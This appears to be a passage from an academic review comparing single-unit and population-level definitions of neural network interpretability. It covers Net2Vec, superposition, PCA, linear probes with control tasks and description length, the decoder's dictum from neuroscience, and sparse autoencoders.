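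A stable vector can still represent something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, possibly because the pictures of CEOs contained suits and ties. They present this sorting as a way to discover biases in a set of examples. The result is also a problem for the population-level definition, because a decoder learns whatever separates the examples from the random pictures, and that may be something that only accompanies the concept.

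### Net2Vec and the best single channel

Net2Vec, the method of Fong and Vedaldi, allows the most direct comparison between one unit and many, because it uses Network Dissection's images and thresholds. It learns one weight per channel for each concept. To mark where in an image the concept appears, it applies the usual top-0.5% threshold to every channel's map, multiplies each map by its weight and adds them:

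z(x) = w₁Ã₁(x) + w₂Ã₂(x) + … + w_KÃ_K(x)

Here Ãₖ is channel k's map after thresholding, and high values of z mark the concept. A second version uses each channel's average activation to predict only whether the concept appears somewhere in the image.

For most concepts the combination beat the best single channel, by up to 0.4 in IoU and up to 0.5 in classification accuracy. An IoU gain of 0.4 is ten times the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires of a detector. The classification test had equal numbers of images with and without the concept, so guessing gets 0.5, and a gain of 0.5 takes a concept from roughly chance to nearly perfect. But these are the largest gains among hundreds of concepts, so they are a poor guide to the typical gain.

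Averaged over 1,189 concepts, classification accuracy stopped improving at around 40 to 50 channels, so the combinations did not need the whole layer. Objects may need fewer channels. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 channels, about 6% of a 256-channel layer, and describes this limit as Fong and Vedaldi's recommendation for explaining object concepts. The number also varies by concept. The outlines of airplanes and sofas kept improving as Fong and Vedaldi added channels. The outlines of birds and cows were best with a small number of channels and got slightly worse with more, and those of television monitors got much worse.

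Fong and Vedaldi attribute these declines to overfitting, and they give similar reasons for the considerable minority of concepts on which the best single channel did better. Many of those concepts fill only about 1% of an image. AlexNet's last convolutional layer represents the image on a 13 × 13 grid, so 1% is fewer than two of its 169 cells. Other concepts had too few examples, mostly under 100 for classification. A single channel has an advantage in these cases because it has almost no parameters to fit, so its better performance doesn't show that the network encodes the concept in just one.

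The concept "train" shows what the combination adds. Channel 96 is the best single channel for "train", but the first train ranks 27th among the images that activate it most. A person looking only at its top images would probably not call it a train detector. Most of the top images for the learned combination show trains, although some show buses and one shows a washing machine.

The weights also let us compare concepts. Each concept has a vector of weights, and if two concepts have similar vectors, the network represents them with similar channels. When Fong and Vedaldi grouped these vectors automatically, one group contained dogs, cats, horses, ears, tails and fur, and another contained mountains, rocks, cliffs and ruins. A list of one label per channel cannot record such relationships.

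Many channels also match several concepts. Thirteen channels in the last convolutional layer matched more than one concept with an IoU above 0.15, which is nearly four times Network Dissection's cut-off. One of them matched horses, sheep and cows about equally well (0.21, 0.21 and 0.20), and another matched washing machines and tunnels. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that some of these channels detect a single thing that the data set has no label for, such as the torso of a farm animal.

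### More features than units

The superposition hypothesis would explain why a unit responds to several concepts. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents along some direction. A layer of d units has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so it can keep at most d features completely separate. According to the hypothesis, networks represent more than d features by using directions that partly overlap.

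For example, two units can represent three concepts, A, B and C, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When several concepts are present, the activity is the sum of their directions. The decoder for a concept takes the dot product of the activity with that concept's direction.

| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
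|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining three combinations follow by symmetry. If the decoder predicts "present" whenever the readout is above 0.25, it is right about every concept in seven of the eight combinations. It fails only when all three are present, because their directions cancel and the readouts are the same as when none is present. If each concept independently appears in half of all inputs, the decoder fails on 12.5% of them. If each appears in a tenth of inputs, it fails on 0.1%. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

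With more dimensions, there is room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles. The overlap of two random directions, measured by the dot product of their unit vectors, has a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000. The probability that it exceeds some limit ε in size is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N random directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so we expect fewer than N²e^(−dε²/2) pairs above the limit. That number is at most 1 as long as

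N ≤ e^(dε²/4)

If the expected number of bad pairs is below 1, some set of N directions must have none. For d = 1,000 and a maximum overlap of 0.2, this argument guarantees a set of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, directions. Doubling d squares that number to about 485 million.

Overlap has a cost. Suppose the layer's activity is h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …, where fⱼ is the unit-length direction of feature j and xⱼ is its strength. Reading out feature i then gives

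fᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The sum is interference from the other features. If k of them are active at strength 1 and their directions are random, its typical size is √(k/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and a signal of 1, the interference is only 0.1 when 10 other features are active, but it is as large as the signal when 1,000 are. A layer of 1,000 units could therefore represent 22,000 features well if each appeared in one of every 2,200 inputs, but not if each appeared in one of every 22.

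If a layer represents more features than it has units, at least one unit must be polysemantic, because each feature's direction has a nonzero weight on at least one unit and so some unit must respond to two or more features. In the example, unit 2 goes up for B and down for C, and no rotation can give every feature its own unit. If layers represent many more features than they have units, the unit-level definition will miss most of those features however good the scoring is, while a decoder can still find them.

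Mixed responses alone do not show that a layer uses superposition. The two rotated units from earlier both mix A and B, yet the layer has only two features, and rotating the axes back separates them completely. A unit can also look polysemantic because the vocabulary lacks the right word, as with the farm-animal channel and the unit that Mu and Andreas found to detect sports grounds. And a network might represent some properties nonlinearly, so that no direction corresponds to them. Distinguishing superposition from these alternatives requires evidence that the layer has more features than units. Researchers in 2026 still dispute how much mixing there is to explain in language models.

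In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in an early ResNet-50 layer that has 256 neurons. They sorted the layer's activation vectors into clusters and took each cluster's centre as a direction. They then scored every neuron and every direction by how similar its five most activating images were to one another, measured with an image-comparison network. The 256 directions scored higher on average than the 256 neurons. The scores did not drop when they doubled the number of directions to 512, which is what one would expect if the layer had more features than units. However, some of the 512 directions could be near-duplicates.

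They also split the neurons into a better-scoring and a worse-scoring half and searched each half separately for directions. The directions from the worse half were as interpretable as those from the better half. This strongly supports the population view, because someone examining the neurons one at a time would have dismissed the worse half.

The score itself is less reliable. Klindt and colleagues checked the image-comparison network against people's judgements of neurons, and agreement reached at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, so they used only an early one. The score also favours clustering, because it rewards similar images and clustering groups them together. Like other tests that use only the top images, it cannot detect when a direction also responds weakly to unrelated things.

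### Neurons or principal components

In neuroscience, the case for population codes starts from the ambiguity of a single neuron's response. For example, a motor neuron's firing rate can depend on the cosine of the angle between the arm's movement and the neuron's preferred direction. Such a neuron fires equally for movements 60 degrees to the left and 60 degrees to the right of that direction. A second neuron that prefers leftward movements resolves the ambiguity, and pooling many neurons averages out their noise. Many biological neurons also have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so an account based only on the clearly tuned cells leaves out much of what the population does. Klindt and colleagues applied their method to three sets of recordings from the visual system and found that their conclusions largely held there. As in the artificial network,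 this result is consistent with superposition but does not establish it.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, borrowed a related idea from neuroscience. A tuning dimension is an attribute of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons' activity. They searched for these dimensions in the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using activations from a million images. Their methods included principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the direction along which the activity varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. ICA looks for statistically independent directions, which need not be at right angles.

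Dey and colleagues expected to find seven attributes, based on earlier work on individual neurons in these layers: the frequency, angle and phase of edges, and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. The researchers themselves judged the components by looking at generated images, and they warn that people more easily notice the changes they expect. The experiment shows that directions over many units can recover attributes that researchers had identified from single neurons, but it did not test whether those directions are easier to understand than single neurons.

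That comparison came in the final version of a second study, which moved from InceptionV1 to AlexNet. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (first posted in 2020, published in 2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues argue that an explanation should be both understandable and complete, meaning that it accurately reflects what the network does. A layer's equation would be complete but useless to a reader. A description of a few neurons is easier to follow but may leave out most of the layer's activity. The researchers compared the highest-variance neurons with the highest-variance principal components.

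The first measure of completeness is the share of a layer's total variance that the top k directions explain. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, explaining 80% of the variance took 42 principal components (about 1% of the available directions) or 2,782 neurons (about 68%). The second measure is ablation. In most layers, removing the top principal components reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy more than removing the top neurons.

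To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two versions of a row of images for each principal component or neuron. One version was ordered from low to high activation and the other was shuffled, and participants were asked to pick the one with a coherent transition. On average, they were more accurate for principal components than for neurons in every layer. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. Dey and colleagues conclude that methods for explaining networks like AlexNet should not use neurons as their basis.

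PCA chooses its directions to explain as much variance as possible, so the variance result could not have favoured neurons. Only the size of the gap is informative, because it shows that the activity of thousands of units is highly correlated. The ablation comparison also partly favours components, since removing 42 components deletes far more of the layer's activity than removing 42 neurons. The human study doesn't depend on this advantage and is better evidence. But seeing that images change smoothly along a direction is easier than naming a concept that the direction matches, so a component could pass this test and still fail Network Dissection's. Principal components are also at right angles to each other, so a layer has no more of them than it has units. If superposition is common, principal components, like neurons, can't give every feature its own direction. Sparse autoencoders try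 to overcome this limitation by learning a much larger set of directions.

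## The objection that a decoder makes every supervised network interpretable

A decoder can find concepts that no single unit matches, but it can hardly fail to find the concepts that a supervised network has learned to classify. A network that recognises zebras accurately must have a layer from which a linear decoder can read "zebra", because the network's own final layer is a linear decoder. If this is enough to make a network interpretable, then every accurate classifier is interpretable, and the word means no more than "accurate".

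### The argument in steps

The objection is aimed at the simplest form of the population-level definition. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) states explicitly that one can measure concept-based interpretability by how accurately a linear predictor recovers the concept on held-out examples. The argument against this definition has five steps.

1. A layer is interpretable for a concept to the extent that a linear decoder can read the concept from it on held-out examples.
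2. A classifier turns its last hidden layer h into class scores Wh + b and picks the class with the highest score, which makes its output layer a linear decoder.
3. The classes are human concepts, because people chose and labelled them.
4. The best linear decoder for the classes does at least as well as the network's own. Apart from errors in fitting, the last hidden layer's score for the trained classes is therefore at least the network's accuracy.
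5. So an accurate classifier is interpretable for its trained classes, whatever its units respond to.

Under premise 1, interpretability and discriminative power become the same measurement for these classes, so discriminative power guarantees interpretability. But Bau and colleagues hold that the two are different qualities and that neither guarantees the other.

The parts of this argument have been published, though apparently not the whole. Alain and Bengio come closest, pointing out that the training loss directly pushes the last layer towards linear separability and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Their last ResNet-50 probe illustrates premise 4. It took the same channel averages as input as the network's own output layer, so its accuracy is mostly a second measurement of how well the network classifies ImageNet.

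*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) also shows that once probe accuracy levels off, it no longer distinguishes the remaining layers, although an unsupervised clustering method still finds structure in them. Because a probe is trained with labels, it can find a boundary between classes even when the activations form no clusters.

Premise 4 is strictly true only for a decoder that chooses among all the classes. A yes-or-no decoder for "zebra" cannot compare the zebra score with the other 999, so it might do slightly worse than the network. The argument also applies only to labels the network was trained to predict. A language model ends in a linear layer that scores every next word or piece of a word, so "the next word is Paris" is guaranteed to be decodable, but "this text is in German" has no such guarantee.

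### Why the decoder needs a restriction

More powerful decoders make the problem worse. Suppose a decoder g reads a concept from a layer's activations f(x). Then g(f(x)) is itself a function of the pixels x, and it makes the same prediction on every image. If g can be any function at all, it follows that

best accuracy of g(x) ≥ best accuracy of g(f(x))

An unrestricted decoder does at least as well on the raw pixels as on any layer that the network computes from them. This is the data processing inequality with accuracy in place of mutual information. If the decoder's accuracy were the measure of interpretability, no layer could be more interpretable than the pixels.

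Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, draw a stronger conclusion about the language model BERT. If BERT gives every sentence different activations, one can in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so nothing is lost. Writing S for the sentence and T for a grammatical property of it,

I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

If BERT's activations are different for every sentence, they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same would be true of an untrained network that kept all sentences distinct. A perfect decoder would therefore measure a property of language rather than of BERT.

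Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless recommend the most accurate decoder available when the aim is to estimate information. Any decoder gives a lower bound on the information in a representation R:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H(T) is the prior uncertainty about the property, and H_q(T | R) is the decoder's cross-entropy, which is its average error in bits. A better decoder has a smaller error and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the network encodes grammar or the decoder has merely learned it.

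Pimentel and colleagues tested how much BERT adds to fastText, a fixed list of word vectors that ignores context. English part-of-speech tags have 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Decoders reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits for BERT. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and in some of the others the gain was clearly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The trained decoders were evidently far from perfect, and their results depended as much on how easily they could learn as on how much information was there. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a definition of "ease of extraction", which they do not supply.

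Restricting decoders to linear functions is a rough way to limit what they can extract. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) shows that a linear probe estimates the information more accurately when a wider gap separates the classes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead redefines information as what one can learn from a limited amount of data. That quantity does not obey the data processing inequality, so a later layer can have more of it than the input. The population-level definition needs some limit, whether on the decoder or on the data, because without one it cannot distinguish a trained layer from pixels.

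### Any labels fit 257 points

Linear decoders are also flexible when a layer is wide. Over 256 units, a decoder has 256 weights and an offset, which makes 257 adjustable numbers. Take 257 images, give each a label yᵢ of +1 or −1 in any way you like, and require

w·h(xᵢ) + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 257

These are 257 linear equations in 257 unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of labels as long as the points do not all lie on one hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a plane. With two units, the limit is three points, which a straight line can separate under any labeling if they are not all in a row. With four points, some labelings cannot be separated. In the earlier example with concepts A and B, no linear decoder can read "exactly one of A and B" from the two units.

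A linear decoder's ability to fit arbitrary labels declines gradually beyond 257 points. By Cover's counting theorem, exactly half of all possible labellings of 514 points in general position still have a perfect linear decoder.

This matters because concept experiments often use few examples. The concept vectors of Kim and colleagues can be trained on about 30 pictures of a concept. A decoder over 256 units will normally separate 30 pictures of stripes from 30 random pictures perfectly, but it would do the same if the 60 pictures were split into two groups at random, or if the network were untrained. A perfect fit to so few examples therefore shows nothing about the concept, and the decoder has to be tested on new ones.

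A decoder should be tested on new stimuli, not just new recordings of the stimuli it was trained on. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, discuss a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It would work on new recordings of the same two pictures even in the retina, where the responses to cats and dogs in general are badly tangled. Adding more pictures does not help if the same ones appear in training and testing, so the test needs different cats and dogs. Even then the decoder may rely on the ears or the eyes, and they suggest checking with artificial pictures that contain only some of the animals' distinctive features.

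They also warn against reading too much into the decoder's weights. Suppose one unit carries a concept plus noise, u₁ = A + n, and another carries only the same noise, u₂ = n. The decoder u₁ − u₂ recovers A exactly and gives both units weights of equal size, although u₂ alone contains no information about A. A large weight therefore doesn't show that a unit responds to the concept.

Testing a decoder on new examples can show that it has memorised its training set, but it does not answer the triviality objection, because the network's own output layer, used as the decoder, works exactly as well on new images as the network does.

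### Concepts outside the training labels

The simplest reply is to test concepts other than the trained classes. Premise 4 then no longer applies, because the network has no output for these concepts. For example, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* describes how researchers used linear probes to find chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. The concepts included whether White has both bishops and which side has more material.

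A concept the network was not trained to predict can still be trivial to decode if it is easy to read from the input. Suppose a chess network receives the board as one number for each square and type of piece, 1 if that piece is there and 0 if not. A linear decoder on the input can count White's bishops by adding 64 numbers. Decoding this count from a hidden layer then shows at most that the network has preserved the information. The result shows more only if the hidden-layer decoder outperforms a similar decoder on the raw input.

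*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes this comparison for the concept "harmful request". It measures AUC, the probability that a decoder scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both kinds of request, the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.728. Decoders on the activations of four language models reached 0.878 to 0.931, so the models had made information available that the words alone did not provide.

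The decoders' lead over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a set of requests by other writers. The classifier scored 0.640 and the four decoders 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840. The weakest decoder's confidence interval overlapped the classifier's. The decoders flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful. They seem to detect how harmful a request appears, which on XSTest correlated with how harmful it was.

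*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the concept "politician" to explain why such substitutes are difficult to avoid. If all the examples are names of people, a decoder may find a feature for anything political. If the negative examples are random words, it may find a feature for people, because few random words refer to a person. The negative examples have to separate the concept from everything that usually accompanies it.

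Decoders trained to distinguish true statements from false ones have the same weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such decoders failed on simple negations. In response, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes how well decoders work on data unlike their training examples.

Trained classes can also make related concepts easy to decode. You can decode "animal" from a classifier with hundreds of animal classes by adding up its probabilities for those classes. The reply therefore works best for concepts that are not easy to decode from either the input or the labels. Finding that such a concept is decodable is a real discovery about the network. The drawback is that "interpretable" now describes a network relative to a list of concepts, which cannot include the trained classes.

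### Random labels and untrained networks

Researchers who study language models worry that a decoder can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained decoders to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, using its representation in ELMo, a language model with two layers that take account of context. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A decoder can get these tags right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

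They compared the probe's accuracy on the real tags with its accuracy on the random ones. They called the difference the probe's "selectivity", which is a different measure from a unit's selectivity for a concept.

| Decoder on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
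| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four decoders are about equally accurate on the real tags, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer one of them. But the large nonlinear decoder can learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. It also often labelled singular names as plural, such as "Systems" in the name of a company, perhaps because it had combined two separate cues, the final "s" and the fact that the word was a name. The linear decoder made this error much less often.

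An untrained network provides another baseline. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but passed them through a layer with random weights. A linear decoder predicted the real tags almost as accurately from this untrained layer (96.3%) as from ELMo's second layer (96.6%). On the random tags, accuracy was 75.7% for the untrained layer and 65.2% for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that a decoder on the untrained layer relies more on recognising individual words, while ELMo's second layer gives the decoder information closer to grammar.

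Pimentel and colleagues object that this test favours decoders that are bad at memorising, even though remembering individual words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the decoder can explain success on random tags. In its experiments, accuracy on random tags fell substantially when a random network replaced the trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison, accuracy rose after the same change, presumably because they had kept the trained word vectors. Both results show that the control score depends on the network as well as the decoder, so it is a useful comparison but does not measure the decoder's power alone.

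*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents control tasks as the standard check on whether high accuracy reflects the network or the decoder. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied a version with shuffled labels to networks trained on formal tasks such as parity. Decoders trained on the shuffled labels did no better than guessing, while decoders trained on the true labels reached almost 100% in every case but one, which reached 94%. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail* (2026) adds that a decoder's failures need a test as well as its successes, which control tasks cover, because a decoder can miss a concept when there is too little data.

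These two controls don't answer the triviality objection, because the classes a network was trained on pass both easily. In the first control, random labels are assigned to individual images. Images don't recur as words do, so a decoder can't memorise labels that will help it on new images, and its accuracy there falls to chance. The difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is then just the classifier's accuracy minus chance. In the second control, an untrained network does much worse on a hard set of classes because it hasn't been trained to distinguish them. Both controls test whether the decoder has learned the classes itself, but the objection is about classes the network was trained to learn.

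### Charging for the decoder's complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn ease of extraction into a number. Imagine that Alice has a network's activations and the correct labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good decoder shortens the message, because she only has to correct its errors, but Bob needs the decoder too, so its cost counts:

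total length = length of the decoder + length of the labels given the decoder

The second part is −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), which is small when the decoder gives the correct labels high probabilities. One way to compute the total is to include the bits needed to describe the decoder's weights, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The other, called online coding, never sends the weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a decoder, she and Bob train the same decoder on it, and she uses that decoder to send the next block. They retrain after each block until Bob has all the labels. A decoder that learns from few examples makes the message shorter.

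Encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without a decoder. Suppose one decoder guesses for the first 10 examples and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. Each later label takes −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits, so the total is 10 + 990 × 0.0145, about 24 bits. A second decoder reaches the same quality only after 500 examples and needs about 507 bits. Both have the same final accuracy, but the concept was much easier to extract in the first case.

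Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a decoder that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before the model adds context. The lengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online length, real tags | Online length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

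In layer 0, the decoder is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, which would suggest that the word vectors encode random tags better than grammar. Description length ranks the two tasks correctly, since the random tags take nearly twice as many bits. Across ten versions of the decoder, accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. The training method also removed neurons that a decoder did not need, leaving between 33 and 75 neurons in the first hidden layer of the decoders for real tags and between 214 and 308 in those for random tags.

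The two ways of computing the length can rank networks differently. When Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors, the trained network usually gave shorter messages. The exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. In layer 2, the method that counts the decoder's weights as part of the message gave a slightly shorter message for the random network (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one), while online coding gave a shorter message for the trained network (55 kilobits, against 65 for the random one).

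Description length fills the gap that Pimentel and colleagues identified, and it makes the population-level definition depend less on an arbitrary choice of decoder. But it also strengthens the triviality objection, because training arranges the last hidden layer so that a simple function separates the classes. Trained classes should therefore have some of the shortest descriptions.

### Decoders limited to a few neurons

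Limiting the number of units a decoder may read breaks the argument. The network's own output layer reads every unit in the last hidden layer. If the decoder can read only k of them, the network's accuracy no longer guarantees that the decoder is accurate, and premise 4 fails even for the classes the network was trained on.

Suppose each of 256 units equals a concept A, which is 0 or 1, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging all 256 units reduces the noise to 2/√256 = 0.125, and a threshold at 0.5 is right more than 99.99% of the time. With four units the noise is 1 and accuracy drops to 69%, and with one unit accuracy is 60%. The network could therefore be almost perfect even if every decoder that reads only a few units is inaccurate.

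Gurnee and colleagues applied such decoders to more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Choosing the neurons is the difficult part, because there are about 8.8 billion ways to pick five neurons from 256, and the layers of language models are much wider. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among those neurons. For larger k, they repeatedly trained a decoder and discarded the neurons with the smallest weights.

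A decoder over five fixed neurons can fit any labels on at most six points in general position, compared with 257 for the full decoder. Choosing which neurons to use restores some of that flexibility, so the decoder must still be tested on new examples. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a low-capacity decoder is less able to memorise things that merely accompany a feature, so its success is better evidence that the network represents and uses the feature. The claim about use is weaker, since *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) found only a weak overlap between the units that linear probes pick out and the units that matter when removed.

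Limiting the decoder to k neurons also brings its definition much closer to the single-unit one. The two are the same when k = 1, and the objection applies in full when k covers the whole layer, so the answer depends on the choice of k. The score also depends on the neuron basis, unlike an ordinary decoder's. Gurnee and colleagues chose neurons after the nonlinearity for this reason. They see no reason for features to line up with the axes of the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between a language model's layers, and so no reason to expect a few coordinates there to be enough.

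### The output units of the rival definition

The unit-level definition faces a similar objection. A classifier has one output unit for each class, and training raises that unit's output when the class is present and lowers it when the class is absent. In an accurate classifier, the "zebra" unit matches zebras by construction. Bau and colleagues describe a one-hot code, in which each variable matches exactly one concept, as fully interpretable, and a classifier's training labels usually have this form. Any accurate classifier therefore has one layer that scores almost perfectly on the unit-level definition. Oikarinen and colleagues relied on this when they used final-layer units as examples whose correct concept they knew.

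Supervised training guarantees that single units match the trained classes only at the output, because nothing in the loss requires a hidden unit to match a class. For decoders, the guarantee also covers the last hidden layer. Bau and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring hidden convolutional layers, and a supporter of decoders can similarly avoid it by testing concepts other than the trained classes or layers well before the end.

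A single unit in a hidden layer can also match a concept without affecting the network's output. For example, one could add a unit that computes a decoder's direction and set its outgoing weights to zero. Ordinary training isn't designed to add such units, so the example is no reason to distrust the detectors in real networks.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had a parallel argument about brain recordings. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum as follows. Decoding shows that the information is present. A population code must be decodable by something to be a code. To represent something is to carry information about it in a form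 that the system can use. Linear decoders resemble the way neurons combine their inputs, so the brain can probably use whatever a linear decoder can read.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. Researchers already agree that success with a powerful nonlinear decoder would show little, because the decoder could extract information that the brain cannot. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear decoders are greedy too, because they use whatever distinguishes the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

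Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where cells respond to the orientation of lines. Functional MRI measures activity in blocks more than 2 millimetres wide, and the columns of cells for different orientations are only about 2 millimetres apart in humans, so the blocks should blur them together. Decoders can still recover orientation from the scans, and researchers disagree about where the signal comes from. It could reflect uneven sampling of the columns, biases in V1's large-scale map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. More puzzlingly, one study decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion.

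A decoder's failure is also an unreliable guide to what neurons represent. In the front part of the macaque's face-processing system, single neurons strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, yet decoders could not read identity from brain scans of that region.

Even a link with behaviour may not be enough. In one experiment, people judged shapes while decoders could read the shape category from activity in two visual areas. The category was clearer when people answered correctly, but only in the lateral occipital cortex. This suggests that the other area's information did not drive the answers. But activity in an early area can predict behaviour even if it doesn't contain the relevant information in a usable form, because it influences later processing. Ritchie and colleagues therefore want the structure of the activity to predict behaviour through a psychological model. In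 two studies they cite, people categorised objects faster when the brain's response lay further from the decoder's boundary, as a standard model of decisions predicts.

Much of the evidence against the dictum comes from blurred measurements, which are not a problem in artificial networks because researchers can record every unit exactly. But a linear decoder trained on a hidden layer can still pick up information that the network does not use. The decoder has its own weights, and the next layer may combine the units quite differently.

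The last hidden layer of a classifier is the exception. The disputed step in the dictum is true there because the next layer is a linear decoder whose weights anyone can inspect. When a decoder reads "zebra" from that layer, the network's output layer decodes it too, and the network's answer depends on the result. The dictum is therefore safest for the trained classes, which are also the concepts for which decoding is least informative.

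## Learned dictionaries as a middle position

The triviality objection depends on concept labels, which dictionary methods do not use. These methods search a layer's activity for a set of directions (the dictionary) and approximate any activation vector by adding up a few of them. Researchers then judge each direction by itself, as they would a neuron. This compromise lets a concept span many neurons, as supporters of decoders do, but still requires each direction to match one concept.

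### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a one-layer language model. The neurons in that layer's MLP block read from the residual stream and write back to it. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train networks without polysemantic neurons by letting only a few neurons be active at a time. A toy example shows why this failed. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the network's only neuron switches on for A alone, the network predicts A's word perfectly but otherwise splits its probability equally among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always splits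 its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that it was better to leave the network unchanged and build new units after training.

They did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes an activation fᵢ for each feature from the layer's activation vector x, and the decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ to reconstruct x:

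f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_m(x)d_m

Training adjusts the weights, directions and offsets to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_m(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The number of features, m, can be larger than the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors.

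The penalty singles out particular axes, since a rotated set would reconstruct the activity equally well. In the earlier example of two rotated units, an input with only concept A has activations of 0.71 and −0.71. Their sizes add up to 1.41, while the same point is at distance 1 along A's own direction. If A and B each appear in a tenth of inputs, the average total is 0.27 along the neuron axes and 0.20 along the concept directions. Describing the activity in terms of A and B therefore gives a lower penalty, and finding this description requires no labels.

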